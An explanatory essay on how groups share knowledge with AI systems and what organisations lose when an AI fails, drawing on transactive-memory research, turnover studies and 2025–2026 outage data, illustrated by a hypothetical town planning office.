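# Shared knowledge between people and AI, and what is lost when the AI fails

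## Transactive memory and distributed cognition

Transactive memory is a theory of how people who live or work together share the work of remembering. Each person holds part of the knowledge, knows roughly what the others hold, and asks them when needed. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed the theory in 1985 to explain how couples remember, and organisation researchers later extended it to work teams. Since 2011, psychologists have also applied it to what people leave to machines, at first search engines and now AI systems that draft, check and advise. A group that divides its knowledge this way can do more than its members could separately, but it stands to lose something when a member, which may now be an AI, drops out.

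In a hypothetical mid-sized town, the planning office has twelve planners and has used an AI system for two years to compare each building application with the local rules, pick out the objections that carry legal weight and draft the decision letter. Then the system stops answering. Three of the planners worked there long before it came and once knew most of the rules by heart. Two joined last year and have never decided an application without it. The rules are on a shared drive in four versions, and it has been a while since anyone had to remember which version applies to which street. Testing each planner alone would only partly show what the office could do the next day, or if the system never came back, because the planners can ask one another. Whether they ask the right colleague depends on their sense of who in the office knows what, and for two years they have taken most questions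 to the AI.

### How a group remembers

Wegner set out the theory with Giuliano and Hertel in 1985 and developed it in *Transactive Memory: A Contemporary Analysis of the Group Mind* (1987). He started from individual memory, which takes in information, stores it and later retrieves it. Members of a group do these things for one another. If a town changes its limit on roof heights, for example, someone passes the notice to the planner who handles roofs, or she picks it up unprompted because everyone treats roofs as her area. She remembers the limit, and her colleagues remember only that she knows it. When a colleague needs the limit, he asks her. He will ask her again if her answer proves right and start to look elsewhere if it proves wrong, so each exchange also updates his idea of what she knows.

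*A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory* (Wegner, 1995) compares a group to a set of linked computers and names the jobs its members have to keep up: learning who knows what, giving new items to the right person, and using knowledge of who knows what to plan a search. The comparison also supplied the term *directory*. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) explains that computers with separate memories can share them if each holds a short record of what the others contain. In people, a directory is a person's beliefs about who, or which tool, holds which knowledge.

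People build their directories of who knows what from both good and poor evidence. With a stranger, they begin with stereotypes of age and sex. Later they may agree on who does what ("you do the bills"), judge who is better at what, or notice who heard a piece of information first, heard it most recently, or spent the longest on it. Any of these can mislead. *Slippage in the System* (Pearsall, Ellis and Bell, 2008) points out that when team members misjudge a teammate's expertise, they may rely on the wrong source or give information to someone who will lose it.

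Researchers often shorten the definition of a transactive memory system to "a shared understanding of who knows what". Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, object to this shorthand, and their objection matters when estimating a loss. Twelve planners with identical knowledge could understand perfectly who knows what and have nothing to gain from it. A transactive memory system also requires that members know different things, and that they continually store information and ask each other for it, which keeps both the division of knowledge and their shared understanding of it up to date.

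### Couples, strangers and radios

Wegner and colleagues tested the theory on 59 dating couples in San Antonio, Texas, who had been seeing each other exclusively for at least three months. They kept some couples together and paired everyone else with a stranger of the opposite sex. Every pair studied 64 short sentences, each with a word or phrase underlined, from seven categories such as food, history, television and science ("Yeasts reproduce by budding"). The partners sat side by side without talking, expecting to be scored as a pair. After five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, they wrote down what they remembered in separate places. An item counted for the pair if either partner recalled it.

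The experimenters told some pairs which partner should remember which categories and left the other pairs to manage as they liked. The average number of items recalled per pair was as follows.

| | No instructions | Told who should remember what |
|---|---|---|
| Dating couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

Left alone, couples beat strangers by about four items. This is the result that people usually remember, and it is the weaker one: it passed the usual threshold only on a one-tailed test (one that counts a difference in the predicted direction only), and Wegner and colleagues themselves called it "not particularly robust". The drop of nearly eight items among couples who received instructions is much firmer. Their reasoning was that a new scheme can interfere only with a scheme that is already there. The couples did seem to have one. Asked separately which of the two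 knew more about each category, partners agreed on 5.5 of the seven categories on average, against 4.0 for strangers and 3.5 for pure chance. The instructions gave strangers no significant help. (The paper also gives a second, conflicting pair of averages for the strangers, 25.43 and 30.78. They point the same way.)

It is less clear why the instructions hurt couples' recall. Wegner and colleagues had expected partners to waver between their usual way of dividing up what to remember and the assigned one. But couples lost most on items that were in a person's own field and had also been assigned to that person. They recalled 17% of these items, compared with 28% among strangers. Being told to do their usual job seemed to make people worse at it. However, only 21 couples gave complete data for this comparison and nobody had predicted the result, so it is at most a lead for further research.

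Across all the pairs in the experiment, both partners recalled about 5 of the same items, while about 23 items came from one partner only. One partner alone would therefore have had, on average, about 17 of the pair's 28 items, and losing the other would have removed about two fifths of what the pair could recall. This was as true of strangers as of couples, so it reflects how little two people's memories overlap on a list of this kind rather than anything particular to couples. Wegner and colleagues suggested that a break-up takes away more than the partner's knowledge, since it also upsets the remaining person's habits for deciding what to remember. They had no data on that, and the experiments on departing members came later.

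The other founding experiment extended the theory from couples to work groups. In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble a transistor radio, some in groups and some individually. A week later everyone worked in groups of three. Those trained in a group stayed together, and those trained individually were grouped with people they had not trained with. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios.

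Liang and colleagues concluded from films of the groups that training together helped mainly by letting members build a transactive memory system, rather than by making them like each other more or try harder. In a later study, the same researchers gave separately trained groups a team-building exercise. These groups still did worse than groups trained together, which is evidence that familiarity alone does not explain the benefit. Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) gave people no joint training, only a ranking of their teammates' skills at the parts of the task, and this improved both the groups' transactive memory and their performance. So a group can get its directory of who is good at what from written information, without having worked together.

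The usual signs of transactive memory also come from the films. The raters looked at whether members remembered different parts of the job (specialisation), trusted one another's knowledge of the radio (credibility) and worked together smoothly (coordination). In the planning office, specialisation means that one planner knows roofs and another knows drainage. Credibility means that the others act on what the first planner tells them about roofs without looking it up. Coordination means that an application passes between the two without a meeting.

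Lewis (2003), in *Measuring Transactive Memory Systems in the Field*, turned these signs into a questionnaire of 15 items, each answered on a five-point scale, so that researchers could study teams they could not film. She tried it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 consulting teams of business students and 27 teams in technology companies. A summary from UC San Diego gives reliabilities above .80 for the three sub-scales, meaning that answers to questions about the same sign were consistent with each other.

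The questionnaire is easy to administer, which also makes it easy to misuse. Lewis and Herndon warn that the signs are symptoms of a transactive memory system, not parts of it, and that none means much alone. Twelve planners with the same training might coordinate well because they all know the same things. Staff might trust an AI completely without relying on it for anything they don't know themselves. A consultant who finds high trust in the AI therefore can't conclude from that alone that staff depend on it deeply.

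### When the system includes tools

Wegner's theory concerns what people know about what others know. Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who studied navigation aboard a US Navy ship, included tools as well as people. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) he treated the team on the bridge, together with its charts, instruments and log, as a single system that works out where the ship is. One sailor sights a landmark and reads off a bearing, another writes it down, and a third draws it as a line on the chart. The ship's position is where the lines from different landmarks cross, and no single person computes it. Distributed cognition, in this sense, is the view that people and tools often do the thinking together, so researchers should study the whole system and follow the information as it moves from one form to the next.

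A tool can be part of such a system without knowing anything. One example, from Hutchins's paper on airline cockpits, is the speed bug, a movable marker on the rim of the airspeed dial. Before landing, the crew look up the right speeds for the aircraft's weight and set the markers. A pilot then only has to see where the needle is relative to them. The marker has no beliefs about speed, and nobody trusts it the way they trust a colleague, but without it the pilot would have to remember several numbers at one of the busiest moments of the flight.

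Hutchins also saw the ship's gyrocompass fail as the ship was coming into harbour. The crew had to correct every bearing by arithmetic that the instrument had made unnecessary. They struggled at first, then fell into a new way of dividing the sums that nobody had planned. This is only one case, but Hutchins observed it closely, and it is an early record of people adapting under pressure to the loss of a machine they had relied on for part of their thinking.

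The two theories lead an assessor to look for different things. An assessor who applies transactive memory to the planning office will ask the staff what they know and whom they consult. That will bring out the roofs and the drainage, but it may well miss that the AI also sorted each morning's applications by legal deadline, because no one thinks of a sorted list as knowledge. An assessor who follows an application from desk to desk, as Hutchins followed a bearing, will find the list. But following the paperwork reveals little about misplaced trust, which is where directories are useful. The theories overlap. *Transactive Memory in Small, Intimate Groups* (2018) reviews research that treats couples as distributed cognitive systems, and it lists among the field's core problems the difficulty of showing that a group's memory is more than its members' combined memories.

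### From partners to search engines

*Google Effects on Memory* (2011), a set of four experiments by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published in *Science*, was the first well-known work to extend transactive memory to machines. In the first experiment, people answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colour in which words appeared on a screen. People do this more slowly when a word is already on their mind. After hard questions they were slower on words about computers and searching, and the researchers inferred that people who do not know an answer start thinking of a computer.

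The other experiments tested memory. People read or typed trivia statements, and the experimenters led some of them to believe that the computer would save the statements and others that it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be saved remembered fewer of them, and telling people to memorise the material made no significant difference. In the last experiment, people who were told that each statement had been saved in a named folder remembered the folders better than the statements, as someone does when relying on a directory of where information is kept.

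Camerer and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce the colour-naming experiment, one of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* that they tried to repeat. Hesselmann (2020) tried again with changes the original researchers had recommended, and also found no conclusive evidence for the effect. The finding on saved statements has held up better, but Schooler and Storm reproduced it only when people had already seen that the computer kept what they saved. This makes sense, since people shouldn't stop remembering things just because they are told that an unfamiliar machine will store them. It also suggests that people will leave the most remembering to the most dependable tools.

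Offloading information also has benefits. Storm and Stone found that people who saved one file remembered the next one better, presumably because they had less to hold in mind. Gong and Yang (2024) pooled 35 studies and found some evidence that heavy internet use affects memory, with a smaller effect in people who already know more.

Whether any of this counts as transactive memory is disputed. Huebner (2016), in *Transactive Memory Reconstructed*, accepts that some groups of people work as distributed memory systems but sees little reason to think that using the internet extends the mind. A search engine does not take responsibility for a subject, and critics add that people could still find the facts without it, only more slowly. The dispute has since moved on to AI. It matters less than one might think for estimating loss, because a planner who no longer remembers the rule on roof heights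 lacks it when the machine fails, whether the machine was a partner or only a place to store the rule.

### Three failures and two kinds of loss

Three kinds of AI failure call for different estimates. In an *outage*, the AI stops answering for a time and then returns. The planners' directories are still right, and for some work the sensible response is to wait. In a *withdrawal*, the AI is gone for weeks or longer because of an order, a choice or lasting damage. The staff cannot wait that long, so they have to decide again who will know what. In a *silent failure*, the AI still answers, but its answers are no longer reliable. The planners' directories are now wrong in the way that Pearsall and colleagues describe. Nobody looks for another source because nobody knows that one is needed, and the office keeps sending out letters.

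The size of a loss also depends on what one compares it with. Suppose that before the AI came the office had sixteen planners, who decided 48 applications a week, three each. With the AI, twelve planners decide 60. The system goes, and the twelve are as good as planners ever were, so they decide 36. The total loss is 24 applications a week. Half of it, the drop from 60 to 48, only returns the office to its *pre-AI baseline*, what it achieved before it began using the AI. That half is *lost gain*. The other half, from 48 down to 36, is a *fall below baseline*: it leaves the town worse served than if the office had never adopted the system. In general, if A is performance with the AI, B the pre-AI baseline and U performance without the AI now, then whenever U is lower than B

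A − U = (A − B) + (B − U),

where the first bracket is the lost gain and the second the fall below baseline. If U is still at or above B, the whole loss is lost gain.

In this example no planner has lost any skill. The office falls below its baseline only because the town cut four posts once the AI made them look unnecessary. Output per planner has not fallen, so anyone estimating the loss has to specify whether the baseline is the office's or the individual planner's. If the planners have also lost skill and now manage two and a half applications each, the office decides 30 a week and the fall grows from 12 to 18.

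Disruption alone, without any loss of skill or staff, can plausibly leave a group worse off than one that never divided its knowledge. In the 1991 experiment, couples whose arrangement the experimenters disturbed recalled an average of 23.75 items, while pairs of strangers, who had no arrangement to disturb, recalled 27.64. The comparison is rough, because strangers only stand in for what those couples might have managed before they met, and Wegner and colleagues did not test the difference between these two averages.

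The subtraction works for outages and withdrawals, when people know they are working alone, but it can understate the loss from a silent failure. The planners then keep approving the AI's letters, and if they catch few of the bad ones, the office may do worse than it would with the system switched off.

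## What groups lose when a member leaves

Wegner and colleagues could only guess at what someone loses in a break-up beyond the partner's own knowledge. Later researchers measured such losses in two ways. Some formed small groups in the laboratory, replaced one member partway through, and compared the results with those of groups they left alone. Others followed the colleagues of people who died suddenly, since a sudden death removes someone for reasons unrelated to how well the team was working. None of these studies involved losing an AI, but they still give the best picture of how such a loss unfolds, as long as one also considers how an AI differs from a colleague.

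### Survivors who keep the old arrangement

In 2007 Lewis, Belliveau, Herndon and Keller compared three kinds of group on an assembly task: groups that had worked together before, groups of people new to one another, and groups that had worked together and then had one member replaced. The groups with a replaced member did worse than both of the others. Kush (2016), in *The Influence of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems*, takes this as a sign that a group with a damaged transactive memory system may do worse than a group with none.

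The remaining members had kept dividing the work in a way that suited someone who had left. Lewis and Herndon trace the poor results to errors in how members passed on and looked for knowledge, rather than to gaps in their understanding of who knew what. In the planning office, this would happen if the drainage specialist left and her replacement knew a lot about listed buildings but little about drains. Her colleagues would keep bringing him drainage questions, and nobody would think to ask him about listed buildings.

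When the researchers coached groups to pause and reflect on what the group now knew, the harm disappeared, and those groups did better than groups that had lost nobody. So most of this loss came from a mistaken arrangement that people could correct once someone told them to look at it. An assessor can count the loss as avoidable only where somebody has the job of calling the pause.

Groups also neglect newcomers for simpler reasons. Silicon Canals describes a June 2026 study by Phlegar, del Rosario, Dumitru and West, in which two people chatted for five minutes before a third joined them to choose one of four applicants for a pilot's job. The researchers gave some of the information each team needed to only one member. Across 370 teams, 28.7% chose the right applicant when an original member had that information, and 15% did when the newcomer had it. Five minutes of chat can hardly produce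 a division of knowledge, so not all neglect of newcomers comes from clinging to an old division.

In Kush's own experiment, 68 groups of three people built an electrical circuit. As in the radio experiments, members trained either together or separately, to make some groups' transactive memory systems strong and others' weak. Kush then replaced one member in some groups of each kind. Turnover hurt the weak groups and left the strong ones largely unharmed, although Kush had expected the strong groups to suffer more because their members depended on each other more. The weak groups escaped the damage if their members changed jobs afterwards.

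Each result has a sensible explanation. People who know exactly who did what may be slow to change those roles, as Lewis and colleagues found, but they also know exactly what has gone missing. Evidence from workplaces leans towards the pessimistic view. In *Effects of membership change on open discussion and team performance*, Hirst surveyed 41 research and development teams and found that membership change was associated with better performance in newly formed teams and worse performance in long-serving ones. I would not treat the question as settled. In both experiments, though, revising who did what helped the groups that turnover had hurt, and an organisation can arrange this.

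How much a group loses also depends on the skill of the member who leaves. Christian and colleagues (2014), whom Kush cites, found that groups could still use their transactive memory after losing a relatively unskilled member, but both strong and weak groups performed poorly after losing a highly skilled one.

### Open groups and groups with a hub

Most offices restrict, by habit or by rule, who talks to whom. Argote, Aven and Kush (2018), in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, tested whether this changes how much a group loses when a member leaves. The members of 109 four-person groups worked in separate rooms and could communicate only by instant messenger. In some groups everyone could message everyone else, while in the others three members could message only the fourth, who acted as a hub.

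Each group had to build a small program that collected news items, sorted them by date, removed duplicates and let a user search them. Each member trained privately on a different component and was not told that the others' training differed. After 30 minutes of practice, the experimenters replaced one randomly chosen member in 67 of the groups. The newcomer had received the same training as the person who left but had never practised with a group. The groups then had 30 minutes to build the program and five more to think of improvements to it.

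| | Same members throughout | One member replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, open groups | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Errors, hub groups | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| New features, open groups | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| New features, hub groups | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Transactive memory score, open groups | 55.1 | 52.4 |
| Transactive memory score, hub groups | 50.9 | 52.9 |

(The averages for errors and features follow from the regression coefficients in the paper and are approximate. The memory score comes from Lewis's questionnaire.)

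After turnover, open groups did worse and hub groups did better. The harm to open groups is less certain than it looks in the table, because replacing a member added about 0.7 errors with a standard error of 0.86, which could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that the effect of turnover differed between the two kinds of group, since that difference was statistically significant for errors, features and memory scores. But the network and turnover together accounted for only about 6% of the variation in errors.

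The messages suggest why the two kinds of group differed. Each open group had worked out its own way of doing things, which a newcomer could not see, and its members wrote to the newcomer relatively little. In one open group, a member told another that the newcomer was just doing random things. Hub groups had only three channels, so a larger share of their messages went to the newcomer, and their method of sending information to the person in the middle needed little explaining. Similarly, in the 1992 simulation *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover*, teams learned faster than hierarchies but suffered more from high turnover.

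An office in which twelve planners take most of their questions to one AI looks rather like a hub group with the AI in the middle. Argote and colleagues also found that replacing the hub did no more harm than replacing anyone else (1.22 errors against 1.23), but this doesn't show that such an office could safely lose its AI. The hub was picked at random, so it was no more skilled than the rest, and a trained replacement took over at once. Without a replacement, the other three members could not have exchanged any messages. Hub groups that kept all their members also had the lowest memory scores, presumably because their members had little chance to learn one another's strengths. Planners who have spent two years asking the AI instead of each other may be in the same position.

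### Sudden deaths

These experiments lasted an hour or two. Studies of real deaths follow the effects over years, in people who had built their working relationships for their own reasons.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, followed 5,267 medical school researchers who had written papers with any of 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They matched 96% of these co-authors with a comparable researcher whose own eminent collaborator was still alive. The co-authors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8% relative to the comparison group and never recovered.

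The fall grew year by year and became statistically detectable only three to four years after the death. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that a scientist's last ideas take time to use up, and that collaborators may not feel the loss until their next grant application, three to five years later. They also think the permanence of the fall is evidence against grief as the explanation.

After a star scientist died, the output of the closest collaborators fell somewhat more than that of other co-authors, but the difference was small and could have been chance. The average pair had not published together for nine years. Subject mattered more, with output falling further among co-authors who worked on topics close to the dead scientist's. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the survivors had lost access to funders or useful contacts, though they note that they could test only some versions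 of that idea. They conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. Close collaborators wrote about 6% more without the star than they had before, which offset part of their loss, but that estimate is imprecise.

Closeness mattered more among inventors. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to study American inventors whose co-inventors died prematurely (4,714 deaths, according to an earlier draft). Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patents were down 15%. Close-knit teams accounted for the effect. Jaravel and colleagues attribute it mostly to experience, because a collaboration becomes more valuable the longer it lasts and that value cannot be transferred to a new partner.

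When a member leaves a group, the remaining members can lose a source of ideas, a partnership that took years of practice, or both. A planner might use an AI as a source of ideas, asking it now and then for an argument she would not have thought of. Or she might have built a partnership with it, spending two years learning how to phrase a question and which of its answers to check.

These percentages cover only the survivors' output and leave out everything the dead person would have produced alone. Likewise, if the AI drafts most of the decision letters, the loss of that drafting comes on top of any drop in the planners' own work. A fall of 5 to 8% would be hard to notice in any one researcher's list of publications, but across 47 co-authors it equals the whole output of two to four of them.

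Some losses do not show in current output. *Lost Knowledge and New Products* (Akerman and Holzheu, 2026) examines how unexpected deaths of workers in Sweden affected whether their firms started making products the workers had experience with from earlier employers. The death of a worker with average experience cut the chance that the firm would start making such a product by about 0.7 percentage points, roughly 27% of the usual rate. The firm kept selling its existing products, and its accounts would not have recorded the ones it never launched.

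How long the damage lasts may depend on when the person arrived. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, found that when an American startup lost someone who had joined in its first year, employment and revenue suffered for at least ten years. Losing a later joiner caused only a small and temporary decline. Choi and colleagues think that early joiners embody the way the firm works. If the same is true of AI, a department that designed its procedures around an AI stands to lose more when the AI fails than one that added the AI to existing procedures. Nobody has tested this, but an assessor can find out which of these a department did.

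### Disruption, adaptation and two kinds of learning

*The Team Causes and Consequences of Team Membership Change* (Li and van Knippenberg, 2021) reviews 133 studies going back to 1948. It reports that a change of members usually disrupts coordination and transactive memory at first, and that performance can improve later if the team forms new ways of working. Whether it improves depends on how much of the team changes, how much communication the work needs, how adaptable the members are, what skills the team gains and loses, and how much of the work involves handling knowledge. According to the review, the damage can also compound, because bad experiences in a team push people to leave and a bad atmosphere makes it harder for newcomers to join.

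A common way to estimate recovery is the learning curve. If the first case takes *t*₁ hours, the *n*th takes

*t*ₙ = *t*₁ · *n*^(−*b*),

where *b* says how quickly people learn. With *b* = 0.32, each doubling of experience cuts the time per case by about a fifth. To estimate the effect of a disruption, one moves the organisation back to an earlier point on the curve and lets it climb again.

*An Initial Dynamic Model of Transactive Memory Systems* (Anderson and Lewis, 2005) and a later version, *A Dynamic Model of Individual and Collective Learning Amid Disruption*, argue that a single learning curve is often not enough to describe how an organisation learns. In their computer simulation, individuals learn by doing their own jobs while the group separately learns how to divide and share its knowledge. The simulation then subjects the organisation to staff turnover, new technology, reorganisations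 and disasters. Disrupting what individuals had learned could leave the organisation better off in the long run, but disrupting what the group had learned together did harm in both the short and the long run.

The 2005 version offers a possible reason for the surprising half of that result. In it, building up transactive memory could make people so specialised that productivity later fell, and a shock that forces them to relearn may broaden them again. Shared knowledge is harder to rebuild because the group can only restore it by working together, at a time when it is working badly. These findings come from simulations, so they depend on the modellers' assumptions and are not observations of real teams. But the radio experiments of Liang and colleagues, in which joint training beat separate training, point in the same direction. In the planning office, planners would therefore need to practise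 deciding applications together as well as take individual refresher courses.

### The ship that lost its gyrocompass

The closest precedent for losing a machine partner is the gyrocompass failure on the ship's bridge, which Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, examined in detail. A gyrocompass points to true north, so with it a sailor could read off a landmark's true bearing directly. Without it he could read only the angle between the landmark and the ship's bow, and someone had to work out the rest:

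true bearing = relative bearing + magnetic compass heading + deviation + variation.

Deviation corrects for the pull of the ship's own metal on the magnetic compass, and variation corrects for the difference between magnetic and true north. If a landmark lies 40° to the right of the bow, the compass reads 300°, and the corrections are 3° and 14° east, the true bearing is 357°. This calculation is easy to do once, but the crew had to repeat it for one landmark after another while the ship was moving, so the position was already out of date by the time they had it.

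Several people can share the work of adding four terms in many ways, and the crew went through a number of them in what Hutchins calls a "rather chaotic" search. They settled into a stable division of labour that worked, and Hutchins thought it was about as good as a designer could have hoped to produce. Each person had adjusted to what seemed necessary at his own station, and the new division was in place before any of them could have described it.

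This should worry anyone who plans to estimate recovery from interviews. The crew did not know beforehand how they would cope, so they could not have told an assessor, and for a while afterwards they might not have been able to explain how they had coped.

Unlike Azoulay's co-authors, who did not recover in years, the crew recovered within one harbour entry because they had substitutes for everything they had lost. The magnetic compass still worked, and people on the bridge knew the corrections. They also knew each other's jobs. Newcomers to a navigation team start with the simplest tasks, and Hutchins points out that they advance along the same route as the information, from the sighting of landmarks towards the chart. The person plotting the position has therefore usually done the work that supplies the data. According to AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of one of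 his earlier papers, Hutchins credits the robustness of such teams to this large overlap in what their members know.

The planning office has less of this, because the AI does the simple checking that beginners used to learn on. The loss of the gyrocompass was also easier to make up for, because it supplied a single number that anyone with the formula could work out, whereas a planner has no formula for deciding which of forty objections carry legal weight.

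### What an assessor has to measure

Most estimates of the loss will start with the drop in performance on the first day. That drop has to include both what the departed member did and what the others now do less well, and it should be measured on the group as it actually works. Estimates should include the options the group has lost as well as the lost output. If the planning office could take on a large and unusual development only because the AI could read four hundred pages of technical reports overnight, the weekly count of decisions would not show that the office had lost that option.

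The time a group takes to notice a loss ranges from seconds, on the ship, to three or four years, among the scientists. The difference comes from the stock of finished work or ideas that the group can still use after the loss. In an office, letters that the AI drafted before it stopped might keep decisions going out for a fortnight while nothing new was being prepared. An assessor should find out how big that stock is and who would see it shrinking.

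People can easily underestimate how long a group will take to reorganise, because the group may not start on its own. In the 2007 study, groups that had some of their members replaced kept to an arrangement that no longer fitted until someone told them to think about it. Suppose the planners could recover 12 of the 24 decisions a week they lost just by dividing the work differently. Doing so after one week instead of eight would give the town 84 more decisions, even though the initial loss would be the same.

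It also matters who else has the knowledge. A document is a weak backup, as the four versions of the rules on the shared drive show. A more useful record lists the people who could do the task this week, when each last did it, and whether their colleagues know they can.

### Where an AI is unlike a colleague

In most of the laboratory studies, a member who leaves is replaced, often by someone with the same training. When an AI stops answering, nothing takes its place. The 0.7 extra errors in Argote and colleagues' open groups therefore cannot be used to estimate the effect of an outage. The studies of deaths are a better guide, even though an employer can eventually hire someone. An AI that checks rules, weighs objections and drafts letters also does several jobs, so losing it may be more like losing three specialists at once. Li and van Knippenberg list the size of the change among the factors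 that determine whether a team recovers.

An AI can also become unavailable to every group on the same day. In the studies of scientists and inventors, one person died and the rest of the profession carried on, so survivors could look for new partners among people who had lost nobody. If an AI provider shuts down, planners in the next town cannot help because they have lost the AI too, and all the towns will be trying to hire the same few retired planners. We cannot estimate the total loss by multiplying the 5% or 15% found in these studies by the number of people who use the AI, because those figures were kept down partly by help from people who were unaffected. A general failure has the small advantage of being obvious, so courts and ministries may extend deadlines for everyone, which they would not do for one office whose drainage expert had died.

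An AI often comes back from an outage unchanged, whereas colleagues seldom return exactly as they were. The closest research is *Membership Matters* (Arrow and McGrath, 1993), which followed 22 groups of three to five people. Groups that had a temporary guest, or whose members were sometimes absent, did better on a task that asked them to reflect on how they worked. The researchers did not assign the absences, so those groups may have differed in other ways, and the task measured reflection rather than output. Still, the result would fit with the benefit that Lewis and colleagues found from making groups pause.

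Keeping the old division of work is sensible in a short outage, but if the AI is gone for good, doing so repeats the error of the partly replaced groups. Nobody can tell on the first morning whether the AI will come back. An office could decide beforehand when to stop waiting and divide up the work again, perhaps on the second day. If the AI does return, it may have no record of the decisions made while it was away. Unlike a colleague back from leave, it will not ask what it missed, so somebody will have to enter those cases into the system.

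A provider may also replace the AI with a similar one. The 2007 result carries over rather well to this case, since people are likely to keep using the new model for the same tasks and checking for the old one's mistakes. The finding that groups ignore newcomers probably does not carry over. A new model behind the same screen gets every question the old one got, and the planners may not know that anything has changed, so the risk is that they trust it too much, whereas the laboratory groups trusted newcomers too little. But some of what the planners learned about working with the old model, such as how to set out a case and which documents to attach, will still be useful with the new one, an advantage Jaravel's inventors did not have. These studies cannot show how much of that knowledge survives a change of model.

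A death usually destroys what only the dead person knew, but an AI's knowledge can remain intact on a server that its users are not allowed to reach. The users still lose access to that knowledge, and the organisation loses the ability to do any work that its staff can no longer do themselves. It can find out beforehand how much work that is by switching the AI off for a day.

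## Choose which AI failures to assess

Switching the AI off for a day would show roughly how much performance the planning office would lose in a day-long outage. It would show much less about the effects of an order that takes the AI away for six months, or of an afternoon when several AI providers fail together and the spare system is down too. An assessment therefore starts by stating the kind of failure it covers (outage, withdrawal or silent failure), its reach and its length. *Exposure* is the performance that people would lose in that failure over that time. Two consultants who report different exposures for the same office may both be right if one assessed an hour-long failure and the other a month-long one.

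Without the AI the office falls behind by 24 decisions a week, or 0.6 for each working hour. Multiplying this rate by the length of the failure gives a first estimate of the backlog. The estimate is probably too high for short failures, because planners can spend an hour without the AI on site visits and let it help clear the queue afterwards. For failures lasting months, it could be too high if the planners find a better way to share the work, as the navigators did without their gyrocompass. It could be too low if the most overworked planners leave.

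Reach covers both how many providers fail and how many people lose access to them. It is easy to underestimate inside a single organisation. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a financial firm that relies on one outside provider for its customer-service assistant, several office tools and the software that reads new customers' documents. No single use may be critical, but all of them would stop together if the provider failed. An assessor who goes tool by tool will miss this, so the failure to choose for assessment is the loss of the provider.

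The planning office's scenarios might look like this. The shortfalls come from simple multiplication, on the assumption that nobody catches up, adapts or finds another system.

| Failure | Providers lost | Length | Decisions not made | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief outage | One | An hour | Fewer than 1 | Several a month at large providers |
| Overlapping outages | Several | Three hours | About 2 | September 2026 |
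| Long outage | One | A working day | About 5 | Claude, March 2026 |
| Failure of a shared cloud | Several | A working day | About 5 | Amazon Web Services, October 2025 |
| Withdrawal by order | One | Six months | About 620 | US federal agencies, February 2026 |
| Loss of all frontier models | All | Six months | About 620 | None |

The last two rows show the same shortfall only because of those assumptions. An office that loses one provider can probably buy from another within weeks or months. If all frontier models (the most capable systems of the day) became unavailable, it would have to rely on older or smaller models, or on people.

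### How often AI services fail

Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, analysed US data on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud services from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. The data came from Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working for them. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla counted a high-signal disruption day whenever a service drew more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. The four AI services had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

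Claude alone accounted for 39 of the 51 days (Gemini had seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two), and the method of counting probably inflates Claude's share, so this may not be the collapse in reliability it looks like. Ookla calculated each service's median over the whole period, and Claude drew almost no reports until July 2025. Suppose its median day brought 30 reports, which would put the threshold at 300. If Claude had gained so many users by March 2026 that a quiet day brought 200, a minor fault would be enough to cross it. ChatGPT had many users throughout the period, so it takes a much more noticeable failure to cross its threshold.

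A count of reports measures how many people noticed a fault and bothered to report it, which depends on how many users a service has and whether they are awake. Even a perfect count would therefore not measure downtime. On 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed, ChatGPT drew more than 35,000 reports in the United States at its peak and Claude about 1,400, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. Claude's fault lasted longer, however. Gemini drew around 500 reports that day, although Google announced no fault. Downdetector also receives no reports from software that calls a model automatically, such as a program drafting planning letters overnight.

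Providers' own figures look much better. In early September 2026, OpenAI reported 99.64% availability for ChatGPT over the previous 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for claude.ai. Notebookcheck converts these to about eight and 13 hours without service in a quarter. But OpenAI also reported 100% for Codex, its coding tool, the day after an incident affected four Codex components, so the percentages evidently leave out some partial failures.

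IsDown, a firm that monitors status pages, instead adds up the time during which a provider had an incident open. For Anthropic, its *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) lists 24 incidents and about 89 hours, and its *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026) lists 55 incidents and about 282 hours. The February total is about two fifths of the month, which plainly overstates how long Claude was down, because incidents can overlap and many affect only certain models or only some requests. OpenAI's incidents also rose, from 14 to 23, so at least part of the rise in early 2026 came from the services themselves and not just from growth in users.

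Most incidents are short. IsDown puts the typical resolution time in January at 30 to 60 minutes for both companies, though a few long faults raised Anthropic's average to 221 minutes. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) attributes one of the longer incidents, on 26–27 March, to a networking problem inside the company's own infrastructure. The entry stayed open for nearly ten hours, but the error rate had returned to its usual level almost three hours before Anthropic announced that the problem was over, so either time could reasonably be counted as the end of the incident.

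Availability percentages are therefore best read as a low estimate and incident hours as a high one. The planning office would do better to keep its own log of failed requests, which would cover only the model it uses and the hours it works.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

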